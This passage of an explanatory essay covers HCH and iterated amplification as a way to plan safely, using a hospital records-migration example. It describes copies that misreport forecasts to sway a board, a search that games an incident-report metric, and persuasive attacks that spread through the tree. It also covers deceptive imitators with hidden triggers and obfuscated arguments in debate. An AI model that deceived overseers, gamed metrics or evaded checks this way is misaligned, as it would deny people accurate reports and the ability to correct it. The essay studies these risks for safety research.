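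The tree has to divide the task into subquestions itself. If the designer supplies them, the test repeats the weakness of the earlier experiments. Limiting how much each copy can read is just as important, because a copy that can read everything could solve the whole task alone, like the relay player who ignored the notes. The designer should also use a separate set of practice tasks to settle the instructions and pass marks, to avoid the problem that made Ought's accuracy figures hard to interpret.

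Running the test at several budgets makes it possible to tell an overhead from a ceiling. These imaginary results give the share of plans that respect every dependency:

| Budget in tokens | Long thinker | Tree with an overhead | Tree with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 million | 62% | 36% | 31% |
| 16 million | 68% | 50% | 33% |
| 64 million | 71% | 62% | 33% |

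The tree in the third column needs 16 times the budget to match the long thinker, both at 50% and at 62%. A designer can decide whether the tree's other advantages justify the larger budget. The tree in the last column has stopped improving, so a larger budget would not help it. With 200 tasks, if two arrangements get different results on 30% of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 or 8 percentage points, so a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

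The designer should also break down the results by the number of hidden dependencies. If the tree does well with none but badly with eight, it is losing track of connections between its branches. The designer could then let copies search a shared list of everyone's assumptions and run the test again. If the tree does badly even without hidden dependencies, it has a more basic problem, such as poor subquestions or too little time per call.

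If the tree uses a model that has had outcome training, the test measures only whether a tree is a good way to organise that model's work. To test whether HCH could replace outcome training, the copies in the tree need to have learned from human examples alone, and the long thinker should be the outcome-trained planner that the designer would otherwise use. Adding a second long thinker that also learned by imitation would help show whether a poor result came from the tree or from the weaker model. A small trial with people would also help. Ten tasks with 85 answers each would take about 210 hours, and the results could be compared with those of ten people working alone for 21 hours each.

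If the tree's job is to approve a learner's steps, the designer can apply Byrnes's standard directly. The tree receives 100 plausible proposals for the next step of a half-finished project, only one of which deals with a hidden dependency. At 21 answers per proposal, each set takes 2,100 answers, or about $2 with a cheap model. A tree that only rejects bad-looking steps will rank the useful proposal no better than chance. The long thinker should judge the same 100 proposals with the same budget, because a proposal that neither can pick out may be too obscure to be a fair test.

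## Check whether the tree's plans are safe

Giving up outcome training removes one source of dangerous plans, but ordinary human judgement can still produce them. Swindlers use it to plan fraud, and honest people can make harmful plans when they believe a clever lie.

Christiano has argued that particular optimisation pressures make AI systems harmful. He hopes to start with weak agents that lack those pressures and combine them without adding any. He listed several ways the pressures could return. People may optimise deliberately, the tree may favour ideas that are good at spreading, and a copy may start to pursue a harmful goal, either at random or in certain situations.

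*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would class the argument for HCH as a trustworthiness argument, meaning an argument that a system reliably behaves as intended even though it could do great harm. The developer has to show that the system behaves well in a wide variety of circumstances and give reasons to expect this to continue in use. Rare inputs that trigger very bad behaviour, which the paper calls black swans, make both tasks difficult.

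### Goal-seeking inside HCH

Hugh has goals of his own, and a faithful copy of him has the same ones. HCH therefore does what Hugh would do with a lot of help, which isn't always to answer the question. In one critic's extreme example, someone asks Hugh for the capital of France, but Hugh knows that the answer "42" will save the world and any other answer will doom it, so both he and a faithful HCH say "42".

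Suppose the hospital's board will pay for extra helpers only if it expects more than ten mistakes in the records. Hugh's honest forecast is four, but he thinks even four is too many, so he reports twelve. He didn't learn to do this from training, and Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers the incentives of a learner, not those of the people who judge it.

Choosing an honest Hugh helps less than it seems to. As the critic pointed out, someone with a trillion dollars might do things they would never do otherwise, and HCH gives Hugh resources he has never had. After centuries of thought, he might decide that the board is making a terrible mistake and that there is no time to persuade it honestly. His values may also differ from the patients' values.

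One sign of this problem is a forecast that changes when a decision depends on it. The designer can ask two trees for the same figure and tell only one of them that the board's decision depends on it. If one tree answers four and the other twelve, the copies are using the forecast to influence the board. The test's drawback is that copies who don't know what an answer is for make more honest mistakes.

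The designer can also let copies refuse openly and include those refusals in the training examples. But a rule against misleading answers doesn't remove the motive to give them. If the rules forbid Hugh to say "42", he will look for another way to send the message. If several people wrote the examples, following written procedures and reviewing each other's work, that would at least stop one person's private aims from shaping all 85 answers.

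A defender of HCH replied that the first such system only has to be an obedient research assistant that works on whatever people ask, even if it is the wrong question. People could then use it to build something wiser. The critic answered that nothing in the design produces obedience. People are supposed to trust HCH because it imitates a person, but an obedient system would have to stop imitating that person whenever they would disobey. The defender's plan therefore needs a further argument. The temptation to disobey is probably small when planning a hospital's move, but it grows with the importance of the decision.

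### A search for whatever works

Well-meaning copies can also rebuild the kind of optimiser that HCH is meant to replace. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives an example in which one copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound sensible, but the second starts a search for whatever scores highest against the description, and the description may leave out something important.

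A copy at the hospital might ask what a successful move would look like and hear that staff would report very few record mistakes. It then asks which of 1,000 schedules would lead to the fewest reports, and other copies run them all through a simulator. The winner, schedule 614, replaces the one-page incident form with a twelve-page form during the switch, so nurses stop filling it in. None of the copies wanted this, and the first Hugh sees only that the schedule has an excellent score.

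A reader can spot this failure in the record by looking for a question about which of many options is best by some measure, answered with a score but no reasons. The designer can limit how many options a copy may rank by score, and another copy can list ways the score could be high while patients are worse off. Christiano doubts that good sense alone will be enough, because the people in the tree would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He expects success mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on a theory of which kinds do.

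A search can also begin without anyone asking for it. Copies pass on the answers they find useful, and in a huge tree this works somewhat like natural selection. Rohin Shah, summarising Christiano's *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ people could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans.

Christiano's remedy is to make HCH inspect its own work, using two procedures that call each other:

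1. Filtered-HCH answers a question with the help of subquestions, as usual.
2. Filter takes the transcript of that work and asks filtered-HCH for the best argument that something is wrong with it.
3. Filter asks filtered-HCH whether, given this argument, people should treat the transcript as a problem. It makes the check three times and takes the majority.
4. If the answer is yes, filtered-HCH returns a blank symbol in place of its answer.

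Suppose a computation turns harmful by chance with probability ε, and a check takes k times as much work, so it fails with probability kε. If three checks vote on an answer, at least two have to fail for a harmful one to get through, which has a probability of roughly k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, that is about one in ten billion. The vote does little good if the same transcript causes all three checks to fail.

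For that harder case, Christiano relies on the idea that a harmful process with a plan to get past the check "knows" why the plan would work. A good enough checker would know it too. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define "good enough". Let A be the checker and C the process under inspection. E stands for our own expectations, E_A for the checker's, and Φ for any reasonably simple information about what A and C believe. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every quantity X,

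E[ X | Φ ] = E[ E_A[X] | Φ ].

A checker dominates a process if, once we know the checker's prediction, learning the process's prediction would not change our estimate. If the checker predicts 12 mistakes from schedule 614 and the search that found it predicts 3, we use 12. A checker is universal if it dominates every process, given more resources for more complex ones.

The definition describes our trust in the checker but doesn't guarantee that we are right to trust it. Christiano accepts this because we would at least have no reason to expect a trick to succeed. But he doesn't think HCH would be universal if people in the tree could receive arbitrarily complex messages. He also warns that a team may behave badly even when each member is sheltered from strange messages. Shah wrote that he did not understand the self-checking proposal well and wanted a more concrete example of the danger.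 Designers can already use one part of the proposal by asking for the strongest case against a plan and then judging that case separately.

### Persuasive answers and security amplification

*Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, for example by convincing them to sabotage the work. Reliability amplification protects the tree against random lapses, but it can't stop an attack, because if ten copies of the person read the same clever argument, they will all act on it.

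Security amplification means combining copies of a person into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The plan is to assign each question a complexity, k, and find kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The group keeps splitting any question at least that complex until every piece is below kᴬ and therefore safe. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than kᴬ. Christiano hopes that building groups out of groups will make even the simplest attack too complex for an attacker to find.

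This needs a measure of complexity that falls when a copy splits a question. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random in many different ways. If µ(Q) is the chance of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Half the time, the person picks some question and then takes one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. For a subquestion Q′ that could come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, this gives

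µ(Q′) > [ µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + … ] / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than the question that led to it if that question makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion has to leave out about five bits, or five yes-or-no facts, about the original. With the hospital's four subquestions, the limit is 1/8, or three bits. "How many helpers does a ward need?" could come from many plans, so it passes easily. "Should we do what the supplier's letter of 3 May recommends?" could come from very few, and it may pass a whole attack on to the next copy. Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition and expects someone to find a better one.

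He also considered how to test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people who each write one question every 30 seconds produce about two million in a working year. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by choosing questions at random. Testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions therefore seemed easy to him. He would feel fairly safe relying on 100 million questions to contain no attack, but unsafe relying on 10³⁰ to contain none.

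To keep the pieces simple, Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which copies work through pointers and no copy looks at the whole input. He considered three kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | What splitting might do |
|---|---|
| A phrase that makes a copy fail when he reads or thinks of it | Different copies handle different words, and they vary their own wording at random, so an attacker can't easily force the phrase to appear |
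| An argument that is more convincing than it should be | Copies ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], then examine the list of steps that convinced them |
| An intuition that fails, as when a disturbing thought experiment causes panic | Copies ask about many variants and treat each reaction as one piece of evidence |

An argument might still convince the copies at every level, including those examining why it was convincing. Christiano could not think of a plausible example and was unsure whether such an argument should count as misleading.

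Splitting questions this finely makes the group less capable. A person may need to read a whole French sentence to translate it. If no copy is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able only to suggest a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses. He hopes that people who can answer only the billion most common questions could still reach any conclusion together, using books and experts to replace what they had lost. For a planner, this strengthens the capacity objection, because short, simple messages leave out an experienced manager's tacit knowledge.

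He later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own. One critic had pointed out that copies with pointers can simulate any computer, which is also what makes strong HCH so powerful, so each copy might handle one harmless symbol while the group runs an attacker's program. Another reader worried that attackers outside the tree could use their own AI to search for an innocent-looking message that leads the copies to construct the attack themselves.

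Some bad ideas can spread through the tree without an attacker. A participant in the same discussion expected that a copy who received a slightly altered version of one of the most stubborn ideas would drift back to the original. These ideas would look like ordinary human nature taken to an extreme. At the hospital, one might be "let's wait until we are sure". Each copy adds a few weeks for safety and the copy above finds this prudent, so the hospital never moves its records.

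A designer can measure how easily ideas spread by planting a persuasive but false report among the documents. In the hospital's tree, a falsehood that fools one copy at the bottom should affect at most that copy's answer and the three above it. If it turns up in other branches, the copies are passing it on through shared documents or saved answers. If it reaches the final plan, none of the copies above checked it.

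### Whether corrigibility survives delegation

No filter will catch every bad argument, so much depends on how the copies behave after a mistake. Christiano wants them to be corrigible, meaning that they are honest, volunteer useful information and help people notice and fix their errors. He expects a group of copies like himself to behave this way most of the time.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives two reasons why Christiano thinks corrigibility might survive even where copies distort the instructions they pass down. He believes that corrigibility has a simple core, which is easier to teach than the details of human values, and that it strengthens itself. Someone who is very cautious about whether they are really helping will look for new ways they could fail, and become more cautious as they find them. Zhu compares this to people who know they have biases and keep looking for them, which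 tends to improve their beliefs.

A simple model shows how much depends on the second belief. Suppose copies start with 100 points of caution and lose one at each level of delegation, so that none are left after a hundred levels. If each level then recovers a tenth of whatever is missing, the shortfall settles at 9 points, however deep the tree is.

Nobody has measured either rate. Zhu reports that Christiano considers a better understanding of corrigibility one of his most important research problems, and that he would be far more pessimistic about his methods if corrigibility turned out to be fragile or hard to learn. A designer can get some evidence by inserting questions with an unclear purpose at different levels of the tree. If copies near the top ask what the question is for and copies near the bottom just answer it, the tree is losing caution at lower levels.

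### Whether the stand-in merely imitates

A trained model adds a risk that a tree of real people doesn't have. Training rewards the model for matching Hugh's answers, whatever its reasons. It may simply predict what he would say, or it may have aims of its own that good imitation serves for now.

In his 2020 post, Ngo argued that training on immediate approval doesn't settle the matter. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. An ordinary long-range learner would prefer the same actions if its reward were

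R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

Suppose the hospital's program for comparing allergy lists gets an approval of 8, the best next step will get 6, and γ is 1. The matching reward for the program is 8 − 6 = 2. A long-range learner adds the 6 it can still earn, so it values the program at 8, just as a short-sighted learner trained on approval does. A learner that is good at foreseeing consequences will score well under either kind of training, so short-sighted training may still produce a system that makes long-range plans. The two kinds of training no longer match if the learner can tamper with its own training, but Ngo thought a learner was unlikely to discover tampering by accident.

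He also saw a dilemma for overseers. To train an AI system that builds rockets, the overseer has to judge months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. But forecasts that detailed could also reproduce a manipulative plan accurately enough to manipulate the overseer. Vaguer forecasts would protect the overseer but couldn't train a rocket builder. The overseer could wait to see how the rocket turned out, but basing approval on outcomes would bring back the incentive for long manipulative plans.

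Shah agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted thinker. He still defended such training because a small error in approval, unlike one in a reward, probably can't make a catastrophe score well. In a boat-racing game, an agent had learned to circle for points, and a person approving each move would have stopped it. Ngo replied that a person who noticed the circling could also correct the reward. They traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often use habits and rules instead, as when they reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs.

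Hubinger replied to Ngo that when a model learns to imitate HCH, nobody judges how useful its answer is, so training rewards manipulation only if HCH would have done the same. Ngo called this a reasonable point in theory, but didn't expect imitation to keep up with other methods.

Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), developed the idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. A model can reason about the distant future purely as a way to work out what HCH would do. If asked when the wards should switch, it might predict how many patients will arrive in January, because Hugh would take that into account. But its goal is to give the answer HCH would give, and it has no preference about what happens in January, so it has no reason to deceive anyone about the results.

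The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a plan with carefully chosen effects far in the future requires someone to reason about those effects, whatever the parts of the system look like. Hubinger agreed, but denied that the reasoning has to serve a goal of the model's own. Another commenter, dxu, argued that a model which imitates HCH accurately will copy any deception in HCH, while a model too crude to copy the deception is probably also too crude to copy the planning. Hubinger called the first claim obviously true. He proposes imitating only something that wouldn't deceive. He thinks HCH qualifies but is probably not capable enough for the most ambitious tasks.

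That answer makes safety depend on Hugh and his goals again. It also leaves open a question from the earlier discussion: why would training produce a model that thinks "what would HCH do about X?" instead of one that simply pursues X? Shah doubted that it would, and believed that Ngo and the researcher Abram Demski shared his doubt. The difference matters because a model with longer-term aims might give simple answers now to make its later work easier. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, says that a truly short-sighted imitator would never do that, but that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe.

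The obvious test is to compare the model's answers with Hugh's on questions it hasn't seen, and to look for differences that all push in one direction. Such tests can't easily show that very bad answers are rare enough. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. Suppose a company runs 1,000 trees of 85 answers each, and any very bad answer could cause a catastrophe. To stay within that limit, the model can give a very bad answer at most once in 85 million answers. To be 95% confident of that from random tests alone, the company would need about 255 million answers without a failure.

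Random tests could still miss a model that waits for a particular condition before it misbehaves. Shah's newsletter gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored a certain enormous number. Testers can't show it the factors because they can't find them. Christiano suggests training a second AI system to look for such conditions. This system could describe a situation ("the model sees that someone has factored the number") without producing it, and use tools that examine the model's internal workings to predict how the model would respond. Shah found this more promising than earlier versions of the idea, but doubted that it could guarantee good behaviour.

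### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a tree of honest, careful people may approve a bad plan because the argument for it is too large to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had been testing debates in which two people argued for different answers and a judge chose between them. A dishonest debater could often build an argument of many small steps, at least one of them wrong, in which the opponent couldn't find the error. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

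For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible smaller factors into a million parts, and says of each part that it contains no factor. All but one of these statements are true. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of pointing to the false statement.

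The judge has no good rule for such cases. If the opponent must find the error, the dishonest debater wins, but if the opponent only has to insist that there is an error somewhere, anyone can defeat a long and correct argument. A tree that checks a plan has the same problem. If a plan depends on 1,000 forecasts, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right, assuming independent errors, yet a copy who checks any one of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

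In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution, prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

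The estimator no longer has to find the error. It can give each of the million parts of the range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. The prover gains almost nothing by challenging one of these estimates, because even if that part certainly contains no factor, the correct probability is only slightly higher. But the small chances of a factor add up to one expected factor over the whole range, so the estimates don't support the main claim. A dishonest prover could win only by knowing more than the estimator about where the error is.

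Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The most demanding assumption is that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of their parts make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true isn't stable. If the estimator lowers its probability for each step from 100% to 99%, the chance that all of them hold falls to 37%. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the honest prover can't establish those. People also have to judge the final questions correctly, and developers have to train both systems to play well.

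Stability is useful to a planner in any case, because it means the argument for a plan's safety can still hold when a few forecasts are wrong. The hospital's plan doesn't depend on every record reaching the new system correctly, since each ward has printed allergy lists and the old system stays readable. If a plan is safe only when hundreds of forecasts are all correct, the copies should reject it or ask for backups, even if they can't find a mistake.

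The same caution applies when the tree approves a learner's steps. If the learner solves a hard problem without visible reasoning, the copies have only the proposed step and whatever explanation the learner gives, which may have little to do with how it found the step. The copies can still check the explanation's claims against other documents, but they shouldn't approve the parts they can't confirm. Some good steps will then score too low, and the learner will have to propose them again with evidence that Hugh can check.
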